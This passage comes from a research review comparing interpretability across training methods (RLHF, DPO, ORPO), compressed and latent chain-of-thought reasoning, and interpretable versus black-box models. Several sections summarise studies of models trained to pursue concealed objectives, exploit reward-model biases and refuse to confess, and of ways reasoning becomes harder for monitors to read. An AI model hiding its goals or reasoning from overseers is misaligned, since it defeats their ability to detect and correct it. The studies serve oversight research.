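The comparison shows that removing the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. It isn't a controlled test of which pipeline over-optimises more, because the RLHF curve came from other researchers' experiments. Neither pipeline's training figures are a reliable sign of over-optimisation, so developers using either method have to judge fresh responses some other way. In RLHF, the reward model's score can keep rising while quality falls, and in DPO, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had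 much relation to the win rate.

### An audit for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors can discover a goal that a model has learned but doesn't disclose. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases of reward models, an objective they called reward model sycophancy, and not to reveal that objective. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, then investigated the model using behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data.

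Marks and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. With only four teams, we can't separate the effect of data access from differences in skill. Because the objective was planted, the audit also doesn't measure how often ordinary RLHF or DPO produces one.

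Someone with a list of reward models' biases could have predicted many of this model's odd habits, but the list would not have shown whether the model had learned each habit separately or was pursuing whatever reward models favour. A model with that general goal might also exploit a bias that nobody had listed. The training data seem to have helped most, and a developer who uses DPO has training data too.

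*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. The auditor, also a language model, could chat with the target and use one extra tool, but it had no access to training data. A run succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right. With chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The most useful tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many pieces of text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. Sparse autoencoders made little difference on any type of target.

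The training method affected how hard a model was to audit. Models trained on documents describing their behaviour were easier to catch than models trained on examples of it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning or KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), a preference method that learns from individual responses labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. KTO produced the more secretive models. But the researchers had used confessions as the bad responses in the KTO training, so this doesn't mean that training without a reward model generally makes models secretive.

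### How DPO makes a model less toxic

Developers seldom train a model to hide something, so studies of ordinary preference training are more relevant to whether DPO leaves readable traces. Lee and colleagues proposed in 2024 that DPO reduces toxic language by reducing the activity of a few neurons that promote toxic words. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation on four models, including GPT-2 Medium for comparison with the earlier work.

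Each neuron in an MLP layer adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by how active the neuron is, to the model's running total of activations. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for one direction in the activations, to separate toxic text from other text. They then picked the 256 neurons whose lists pointed most closely in the toxic direction. They set these neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO and measured how toxic the outputs were. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 1.

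| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Four large groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. The rest came from small shifts throughout the network. After DPO, slightly more than half of all MLP neurons pushed less in the toxic direction and the others pushed more, which left a net reduction.

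Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that pushed less towards toxicity into four groups, by whether their lists pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations had been positive or negative. Patching all four groups came close to or exceeded DPO's effect. This explains less than it seems to, because the groups contain about half of the MLP neurons and the researchers had selected them for moving away from toxicity.

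A change that is spread across a network can still be easy to describe. The researchers turned their findings into a rule that shrinks each neuron's push towards toxicity by 1% and strengthens each push away from it by 1%. Applying this rule to 55% of the neurons, with no training, reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, with some loss of language quality. An investigator could have summarised what DPO did in a sentence by measuring a direction across the whole network, but would have missed most of it by looking for a handful of toxic neurons.

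These results don't show whether DPO differs from RLHF in this respect, since the study had no PPO-trained models. Yang and colleagues suspect that the changes are thinly spread because training penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model, as RLHF also does.

### How three objectives teach refusal

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, directly compared several objectives by training Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models, each with 8 or 9 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests. They used supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on responses that reason about safety first, and ORPO. The training settings were the same for all three methods, but the data was only partly the same. Both kinds of supervised fine-tuning used the same 20,000 prompts, of which 16,000 were harmless. ORPO needs pairs of responses, so it used 11,179 prompts from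 a safety dataset.

Each trained model's refusal direction is its average activations on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. In all three model families, ordinary supervised fine-tuning and ORPO produced directions more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. Adding reasoning therefore changed the representation of refusal more than switching from imitation to preference training did.

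The activation patching results were less uniform. In Llama, a single attention head had the largest effect after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and it worked against refusal. Training with reasoning made an MLP layer dominant, and ORPO spread the effect over several MLP layers. In Gemma, ordinary supervised fine-tuning and ORPO both spread the effect fairly evenly, while in Qwen the MLP layers dominated regardless of the objective. Knowing the training objective was therefore not enough to predict which components had the largest effect.

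The researchers also repeated their ranking of the important parts on resampled data to check how stable it was. Of their results, this comes closest to measuring how easily an investigator could explain the model. In Llama and Gemma, the rankings were most stable after training with reasoning (correlations of 0.81 and 0.93) and least stable after ORPO, a form of preference training (0.63 and 0.39). But ordinary supervised fine-tuning did almost as badly in Gemma (0.45), and in Qwen, the third model family, all the correlations were between 0.79 and 0.90. An even spread of effects is also enough to make a ranking unstable, because small differences then decide the order.

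The spread had practical consequences. After ORPO, Gemma refused 31% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests. Pushing the activations of several whole layers away from refusal lowered this to 20% with only a slight loss of safety, whereas adjusting one attention head made over-refusal worse. Nguyen and colleagues did not have DPO or RLHF versions for comparison, and unlike DPO, ORPO uses no reference model.

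### Reinforcement learning and imitation

Two studies that do include reinforcement learning compare it with supervised fine-tuning. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained models both ways from the same base and on the same data. They compared the resulting models using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for several models and shows how strongly each model uses each feature. Supervised fine-tuning quickly added many specialised features. Reinforcement learning changed the features less and kept more of the base model's structure.

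*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference in the attention heads that a three-billion-parameter Qwen model used for science questions. After two passes through the data, supervised fine-tuning had kept 59.0% of the base model's important heads, and reinforcement learning had kept 72.5%. The study covered one model, and its reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model, so the two methods weren't independent alternatives.

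If reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does, autoencoders trained on the base model should remain usable for longer. Reinforcement learning may not have the same advantage over DPO, which also penalises movement away from a reference model.

### The closest comparisons of DPO with RLHF

No study so far shows that DPO-trained models are harder to interpret than RLHF-trained ones, though two studies report internal differences that could be mistaken for evidence of this.

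Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared four pairs of models with about seven billion parameters, before and after further training. They estimated how much each connection between a model's parts mattered while it solved mathematics problems. After PPO or GRPO, connections were generally stronger and their patterns more varied. After DPO, the changes were smaller or inconsistent, but only one pair used DPO, and its base model and training data differed from those of the other pairs. It is also unclear whether stronger and more varied connections would make a model harder or easier to understand, though if anything, an investigator would have more active pathways to trace.

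Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, made a more direct comparison. They trained three models of three to four billion parameters with six methods each, including PPO and DPO, on versions of the same preference dataset. For each preference pair, they took the activations at the end of the chosen response and subtracted those at the end of the rejected one. They then tested how well a linear probe could distinguish this difference from the one obtained by subtracting in the opposite order. The better the probe does, the more easily a simple tool can read from the activations which response people preferred.

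In the Llama and Qwen models, DPO and ORPO made preferences harder to decode with the probe. PPO and SimPO made little difference, and KTO and GRPO made preferences easier to decode. In a crosscoder analysis, DPO appeared to have rotated features that the trained and starting models shared, while ORPO appeared to have weakened them.

This is the best evidence that DPO obscures a model's internals, but it has several weaknesses. KTO and SimPO also train without a separate reward model, and KTO did best, so the missing reward model can't be the general cause of obscured internals. Sinha and colleagues attribute the problem to objectives that treat the gap between two responses' log-probabilities purely as a classification signal, and they group SimPO with PPO as a method that improves the policy iteratively. This explanation doesn't fit SimPO, which, like DPO, trains on a fixed set of response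 pairs and compares their log-probabilities.

The result for ORPO may partly reflect damage to the model. Llama's score on a general conversation benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12 after ORPO, while DPO raised it slightly to 6.45, so this explanation doesn't apply to DPO's result. But a linear probe detects only information arranged along a single direction, and DPO may have rearranged the information without making it less accessible to other tools. The study also included no causal tests, so it doesn't show whether the models used the information the probe detected.

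### How much would a second training run differ?

Comparisons like these usually examine one trained model per method. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, asked how much two models differ when the same training is repeated. They applied sparse autoencoders to two layers of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and recorded which features in the earlier layer tended to be active with which features in the later one. Each pairing is an edge, and they kept the 10,000 strongest edges for each model.

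The table shows how many of those edges differed between models, converted from the distances they reported. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning.

| Training | Between the base model and a trained model | Between two runs of the same training |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 294–317 | 175–194 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 161–181 | 154–170 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 172–197 | 180–201 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly changed the model by more than repeat runs differed from each other. DPO was borderline, because only one of its four runs was further from the base model than any two runs were from each other. With 12 or 60 training steps, three of the four were. The GRPO runs were no further from the base model than from one another, although GRPO had measurably improved the model's performance on its task. We can't tell whether GRPO changed the graph, because a change common to all the runs could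 be hidden by the variation between them.

DPO also moved the model less than supervised fine-tuning at the same number of steps, with no overlap between the two sets of runs. Its learning rate was ten times lower, which may explain the difference. If DPO does change a model less, tools made for the base model might work better on a DPO-trained model than on a supervised fine-tuned one.

Rebuilding the same graph on a different type of GPU changed it about as much as training a new model did. Chen and colleagues had originally concluded that DPO's effect grew with more training, but withdrew that conclusion after rebuilding all the graphs on one type of GPU. They also found that an apparent sign of reinforcement learning, a graph dominated by a few features, was already present in the base model, where the top 1% of the later layer's active features received 42.7% of the total weight.

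Sinha and colleagues' finding may still hold despite these results, because a probe's accuracy may vary less between runs than this graph does. But we can't attribute a difference between one DPO model and one PPO model to the method until someone repeats both. Chen and colleagues show that repeating one recipe four times can't give a p-value below 1/5, however large the measured change. Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. If four runs of each fall into non-overlapping ranges, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 35.

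Even a reproducible change in the graph may not reflect a change in how the model works. Chen and colleagues found that disrupting the features that appeared only in the fine-tuned model's graph changed that model's output far more than disrupting random features did. But at two of three graph sizes, those features mattered less in the fine-tuned model than in the base model, relative to the features found only in the base model's graph. If fine-tuning had built a new mechanism, the pattern should have been the opposite. At the third size, the test failed its validity check.

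## Does training for shorter or hidden reasoning make models harder to oversee?

Developers can make a reasoning model cheaper to run by training it to write a shorter chain of thought, or to reason through internal calculations instead of text. Moderately shortening the reasoning seems to do little harm to monitors that look for a known influence on an answer, but it usually makes the reasoning a worse guide to the model's other answers. Hiding the reasoning harms oversight more, because the substitutes for reading it only partly work.

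### Three ways to reward shorter reasoning

Training for shorter reasoning usually starts from a verifiable reward for correct answers. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of adding pressure to shorten the reasoning.

ThinkPrune sets a hard limit. It cuts every response off after L tokens and then checks the answer:

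reward = 1 if the response is correct after the cut, otherwise 0

L1 states a target length in the prompt, such as 1,000 tokens, and penalises the model for missing it in either direction:

reward = correct − α × |target − length|

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

The group length penalty (GLP) compares each response with the others that the model wrote for the same problem:

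λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

reward = 1 + β × λ for a correct answer, or β × min(0, λ) for a wrong one

A wrong answer can therefore lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short. The table shows four invented responses to one problem, with a limit of 2,000 tokens, a target of 1,000, α = 0.0002 and β = 1.

| Response | Hard limit | Target length | Relative to the group |
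|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens, wrong | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 1,000 tokens, correct | 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 1,500 tokens, correct | 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2,500 tokens, correct | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The hard limit treats the two middle responses alike, so it gives the model no incentive to shorten reasoning that already fits. GLP always favours the shorter of two correct responses.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models and one Olmo 3 model, with four to eight billion parameters, on 2,223 competition mathematics problems. They tested the L1 models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. These three targets and the other two methods made five settings per model, or 15 in total.

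### Measuring faithfulness and monitorability

Nobody can directly observe whether written reasoning matches the process that produced an answer, so the researchers measured faithfulness by how much the reasoning helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. For example, after a model judges whether a patient has diabetes, a second language model is given that question and answer and predicts the first model's answer about a similar patient. It predicts once without the first model's reasoning and once with it.

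faithfulness = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the original Olmo model, the reasoning raised the accuracy of these predictions from 64.2% to 77.9%. This gain is 13.7 of a possible 35.8 points, so the faithfulness score is 38%.

Monitorability here refers only to whether a monitor that reads just the chain of thought can tell that a cue added to the question changed the model's answer. In a test of sycophancy, the cue revealed the user's opinions. In a test with medical questions, it was a sentence such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer", where A was wrong.

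monitorability = adjusted detection rate × √(T₀ × T₁)

T₀ is the share of responses to prompts without a cue that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. T₁ is the same share for responses where the model saw a cue but didn't give the suggested answer. The detection rate needs adjusting because the model would sometimes have given the suggested answer without the cue. If a cue raises the frequency of that answer from 20% to 60%, at least two-thirds of those answers are due to the cue. A monitor that flags half of them has an adjusted detection rate of 0.5 / 0.67, or 0.75. If T₀ and T₁ are both 0.9, its final score is about 0.68. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

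### What the shorter reasoning lost

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but some models lost a lot of text without losing any faithfulness.

| Model and method | Reduction in length | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, L1 | about 70% | 38.4% | about 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, GLP | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B, ThinkPrune | 29% | 38.4% | 38.5% |
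| Qwen3-8B, ThinkPrune | 42% | 29.8% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, GLP | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

Most of the losses in faithfulness came from models answering less consistently. If a model says yes to the same question only 60% of the time, no explanation can help anyone predict its answer with more than 60% accuracy. The researchers asked each question ten times to measure this limit. Across the 15 settings, the change in faithfulness correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency, but only at 0.46 with the change in length. In eight of the 11 settings where faithfulness fell, they attribute more than half of the loss to the drop in this limit.

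On the diabetes questions, the original Olmo model answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After L1 training with the 1,000-token target, it answered yes in 91% of samples for diabetic glucose levels, about half for prediabetic ones and a quarter for normal ones. It still named glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed that reasoning reliably, a problem that restoring the missing text would not fix. Faithfulness on these questions fell from 77% to 12%.

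Training did make the reasoning more misleading in cases where a small change to a question changed the model's answer, which an overseer would particularly want to predict. The original models' reasoning already lowered predictors' accuracy in these cases by 2–3 points, and training lowered it by a further 3–8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

Monitorability declined less. In the sycophancy test, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, although some wrote 70% less. Even the shortest reasoning usually began by summarising the user's views and relating the answer to them. In the medical test, most losses were 0.1 or less, but with the 512-token target all three models lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

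The amount of compression relative to the original model, which had a correlation of 0.68, predicted these drops better than the number of tokens left. Olmo with the 512-token target wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, yet Olmo scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. A developer therefore can't choose one length in tokens that is safe for every model.

The monitorability score also doesn't measure how easily a cue sways a model. After GLP training, one of the medical cues changed Olmo's answers 39% of the time instead of 25%. The experiments also don't cover long agent tasks, which prompt much of the concern about oversight. The researchers tried models with up to 32 billion parameters on such tasks, but the models couldn't complete them reliably enough to test.

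### The monitorability tax

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the tests that Lewis-Lim and colleagues adapted, and found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. A large model that reasons briefly may solve the same share of problems as a smaller one that reasons at length, so developers can choose between them. The smaller model produces more reasoning for a monitor to read, and any extra compute it needs is the monitorability tax.

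Suppose a model with 30 billion parameters writes 1,000 tokens per problem, and an equally accurate but more readable one with 8 billion writes 5,000. The compute needed to write a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the totals are in the ratio 30 to 40, and the more readable model uses about a third more compute. These numbers are invented, and the real difference depends on the models and the task.

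A tax of this kind is useful because it quantifies a vague worry about oversight, so a developer can decide to accept the tax for risky uses and avoid it for harmless ones. But two equally capable models aren't necessarily equally readable at a given reasoning length. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and variable relationship between a model's performance and its monitorability. In one Qwen3 model, the relationship was positive for code and negative for mathematics.

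*Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (Kaufmann et al., 2026) examines when developers can safely reward features of a model's reasoning. The three terms in the title describe how a reward for the reasoning relates to the reward for the answer. Rewarding a model for showing each step of a multiplication is aligned with rewarding the correct product, because the steps help the model find it. A reward for a particular spelling is orthogonal because spelling doesn't affect the product. A length penalty is in conflict when the model needs a long calculation to get the answer right, because the model can then earn both rewards only by doing some of the work without writing it down.

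According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this on toy tasks by penalizing reasoning above a fixed length. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which penalizing word count had no consistent effect. These results are compatible if much of current models' reasoning is padding, since a mild penalty can remove padding without creating a conflict. The drop in the medical test under the heaviest compression would also fit this explanation.

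*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that reasoning can also become harder to monitor when the reward fails to capture what developers want. Leaving the reasoning at its full length therefore doesn't guarantee that it stays readable.

### Reasoning without words

Latent reasoning removes the reasoning text instead of shortening it. A language model normally turns its final layer's activations into a word, then uses that word as input for the next step. A latent reasoning model skips the word and feeds the activations back in directly. After a fixed number of these hidden steps, often six, it writes its answer in ordinary text.

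Coconut and CODI, two well-known methods for training hidden reasoning, learn from written reasoning. Coconut starts with a model that writes out its steps and replaces them with hidden ones, one at a time. CODI trains one network to answer with either written or hidden reasoning, and pushes its activations just before the answer to match in both cases. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained small models with each method and measured how many tokens they saved on school arithmetic problems, counting both the hidden steps and the answer.

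| Method | GPT-2 Small: accuracy | GPT-2 Small: tokens | Llama 3.2 1B: accuracy | Llama 3.2 1B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 16.8% | 3.2 | 30.1% | 4.2 |
| Written reasoning | 41.6% | 31.0 | 59.4% | 29.7 |
| Coconut | 33.1% | 9.2 | 35.7% | 10.2 |
| CODI | 42.2% | 12.3 | 56.0% | 13.2 |

CODI used less than half as many tokens as written reasoning, with similar accuracy. But the written chains were only about 30 tokens long, so the savings may not carry over to models that write thousands of tokens per question.

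On two sets of logic puzzles, the hidden steps were almost useless, since the models nearly always gave the same answers when researchers removed all of them. The models' apparent advantage over models that answer immediately came from training on worked solutions, and it shrank to at most 0.4 points when both kinds of model had the same training. A developer could delete the hidden steps for such puzzles, which would save more compute and leave no hidden reasoning to decode.

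Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that most reasoning happens in a model's internal states, even when the model writes it out. If so, the text has only ever shown part of the reasoning, though it could still be valuable, as the sycophancy results show.

### Can people decode the hidden steps?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe could often recover the hidden steps on arithmetic, where those steps do matter. They multiplied each hidden vector by the matrix that the model uses to choose words, then looked at the ten highest-scoring tokens. In one problem, the model had to work out how long Carmen spends on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The tokens included the two subtotals, 30 and 40, and the answer, 70.

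The researchers found a complete correct solution in 65–93% of the problems that the models answered correctly, depending on the model. Solutions borrowed from other problems matched at most 8% of the time, so the matches were not mainly luck. But the search could take some numbers from the question. When the researchers allowed only numbers decoded from the hidden steps, the rate fell to 8–17% for three of the four models. Those models seem to store results without storing the calculations that produce them.

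Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tested explanations without knowing the correct solution. They changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed as the proposed calculation predicted. For the smaller Coconut model, they verified a full solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three such checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. Verified solutions were less common for wrong answers, which are the ones people most need to explain.

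In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give a more optimistic account, based on models with up to eight billion parameters. They found that a simple linear map could approximately convert hidden vectors into the activations of written steps. Small edits to an early vector, chosen to favour the correct answer, changed the model's answer in 22–24% of cases. These edits show that the vectors can affect answers, but not that the decoded words describe how. Removing every hidden vector changed only 10.7% of answers, and replacing them with vectors from another problem changed 2.5%. Replacing written reasoning in the same way changed 95%, so the model relied far more on its written steps than on its hidden ones.

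Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) raise the main objection to decoding in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. They trained a control model whose hidden steps were fixed placeholder tokens, with no activations fed back. If the readable numbers came from latent reasoning, the control should have had fewer of them. But its hidden steps matched the intermediate results of the written solutions more often than CODI's did, although it solved only 26% of the problems and CODI solved 42%. Aswal and colleagues conclude that hidden steps are computation rather than explanation.

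This result undermines the claim that decoded numbers reveal how latent reasoning works. The numbers could still be meaningful, because the control can also calculate at its placeholder positions, and its accuracy fell by five points without them. Removing the hidden steps lowered Coconut's accuracy from 36% to 8% and CODI's from 42% to 26%, so something in those steps matters for arithmetic. Decoding can suggest what that something is, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

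Current models' hidden steps may also be unusually easy to read because the models learned them from written solutions. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-2 using only the final answers. The training signal barely reached the later hidden steps, whose activations drifted away from those of written reasoning, and the model did no better than one that answered immediately. Among the methods compared, accuracy rose with the amount of written reasoning that a decoder could recover from the hidden steps. For now, readable hidden steps also seem to be the ones that improve accuracy, though a larger model might learn useful steps that nobody can read.

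### Overseeing a model that hides its reasoning

A monitor with access to a model's activations may not need readable reasoning. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, trained models with written, hidden or no reasoning to rely on hints, then compared ways of detecting this. The most consistent method was a small classifier that reads the activations while the model writes its answer. It worked about equally well for all three kinds of model. Monitors that read written reasoning could match it on mathematics, where relying on a hint often leaves a visible mismatch between the steps and the answer. They did worse on everyday questions, where many explanations can support the same answer.

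These models had only a billion parameters, and the classifier learned from labelled examples of hint-following. Training such a classifier requires knowing what to look for, whereas a person reading a chain of thought can notice something unexpected.

Google's DiffusionGemma is a partly latent model in public use. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, passing the current tokens and a vector for each position from one revision to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) measured its opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest sequence of calculations a model can carry out without passing through something people can read. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) introduced this measure.

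If the vectors count as unreadable, DiffusionGemma's depth is up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4. But the researchers could reduce each vector to the few words that the model considered at least 3% likely, with no loss on capability tests. Most of these words were guesses at nearby parts of the final text. If the reduced vectors count as readable, the ratio falls to 1.1. DiffusionGemma was also about as monitorable as Gemma 4 on the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, even though it wrote shorter reasoning. This may be partly because it writes long responses in blocks, each of which becomes ordinary text before the next begins.

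The final text can still omit a step the model used. When the researchers asked for a number sequence with every final digit 3 replaced by "Gold", the model sometimes wrote the 3 and used it to work out later numbers before replacing it. Someone would have to read the intermediate versions to see that step.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) want developers to report a version of the measure in their paper *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. The measure is useful because developers can calculate it from a model's design alone, before training. The paper found that opaque serial depth has grown slowly in open models, but that some latent designs could increase it enormously. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, OpenAI has not yet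 moved to long hidden reasoning.

Low depth limits how much a model can work out without writing, but it doesn't ensure that the writing is informative. By design, the measure excludes the effects of reinforcement learning, including length penalties. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that monitors could miss what influenced a model even when the model needed its written reasoning to produce the behaviour. The study tested only harmless behaviours.

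### Training monitorability back in

Developers may be able to repair some of the damage from compression. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards reasoning for carrying information about the answer that follows. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) had identified such information as necessary for monitoring. For each prompt, the model writes several responses, and the reward for one of them is

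reward = (1 / answer length) × log(P(answer | own reasoning) / average P(answer | each sampled reasoning))

Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and 20% after each of three other samples. The average is 35%, so the reward is log(0.80/0.35), or about 0.83. If the answer is equally likely after all four, the reward is 0, because reading the reasoning doesn't help a monitor predict the answer.

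The method caps the reward for the most informative quarter of the samples, so training focuses on the rest. It also limits how much the model can change the answers that follow a given piece of reasoning, which helps the words in the reasoning keep their ordinary meaning. It needs no labelled examples of bad behaviour.

To test the repair, the researchers first used a length penalty to shorten the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model. A language model then graded the reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage (whether it contains every step needed for the answer), using the method from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). The combined score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The table shows how much of this loss the repair recovered and how much of the token savings it kept.

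| Test | Monitorability loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

On the science questions, the repair lost a fifth of the savings and recovered more than half of the loss, a much better trade than would be expected from undoing part of the compression. On the mathematics problems, it lost 27.5% of the savings and recovered 23.6% of the loss, so it had no clear advantage there. The losses were also small, since even the compressed model scored well above 3 out of 4.

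The training reward measures how well the reasoning predicts the answer, not whether it reveals what caused the answer. Reasoning that states its conclusion early could score well without mentioning a cue that had influenced the model. Still, applying the method to models whose reasoning had not been damaged improved monitors' predictions of unsafe behaviour on three benchmarks, so the benefit extended beyond the score that training had targeted.

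## Is there a general trade-off between interpretability and performance or cost?

On noisy tabular data, such as loan records, interpretable models often predict about as well as opaque ones. Interpretability is harder to build into language models. The known methods need much more computing or have worked only in small models, although recent ones have reduced the extra computing needed.

### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's reply

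The statistician Leo Breiman made the classic case for accurate black boxes in a 2001 paper on the "two cultures" of statistics, which Rudin (2025) quotes at length in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. One culture assumed that a simple, usually linear, formula had produced the data, and drew conclusions from its coefficients. The other used whatever predicted new cases best. Breiman preferred the second and accepted that it meant giving up simplicity for accuracy, a trade-off he called the Occam dilemma: "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. His own random forests, which combine many trees, predicted better, but he admitted that no doctor could interpret fifty trees hooked together.

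Breiman also doubted that people can learn much about the world from readable models. Two statisticians can fit different models to the same data, find that both pass the usual tests, and reach different conclusions about what causes the outcome. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, uses the same effect to argue that the dilemma usually disappears. If a dataset has many different models that are about equally good, some of them are probably simple. The Rashomon set makes this more precise. It contains every model f for which

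loss(f) ≤ loss(best model) + ε

where ε is a small margin that the developer considers unimportant.

Noise in the outcomes makes it hard to tell good models apart. Suppose 30% of a group of borrowers default, and nothing in the data shows which ones will. The best model gives each borrower a 30% risk, and a simpler model gives each 33%. If the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 otherwise), the two models' average losses are 0.2100 and 0.2109. In a test on 1,000 borrowers, chance variation in who defaults would typically shift the measured gap by about 0.0009, which is as large as the true gap. If the data determined every outcome, the test would detect even a small difference.

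The argument also depends on simple models being able to approximate complicated ones. A wiggly curve often has a smoother curve near it. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain every curve within that distance of the wiggly one, it also contains the smoother one. Noise helps again, because complex models overfit noisy data, which leads developers to use simpler kinds of model.

This makes a simple, accurate model likely but doesn't guarantee one for any particular dataset, and a developer still has to find it. Rudin thinks Breiman underestimated decision trees because CART, the 1984 algorithm he had helped to develop, chose splits by rules of thumb and never optimised the whole tree. Newer algorithms can find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes. Rudin's idea of a simple model is also broader than a linear formula. It includes generalized additive models, which have the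 form

prediction = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(income) + …

where each f is a curve that people can plot and read. A linear model of reoffending has to change the risk by the same amount for every year of age, while an additive model can let the risk fall and then level off.

### Credit scores and manhole fires

Bruce Hoadley, who commented on Breiman's paper, had already seen this in practice when he designed credit-scoring models at Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score. He found that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics did equally well on new data. He tried to improve a readable scorecard by adding adjustments for overlapping groups of borrowers, but none of them helped. The scorecard also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had built from the same data. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin says it is the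 norm and cites similar results on newer FICO data.

Her own example is a project that began in 2007 to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and electrical records going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which produced models that power engineers could read. The engineers' comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem. Readability therefore improved accuracy in a way that a comparison on a fixed dataset can't measure.

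### Recent measurements on tabular data

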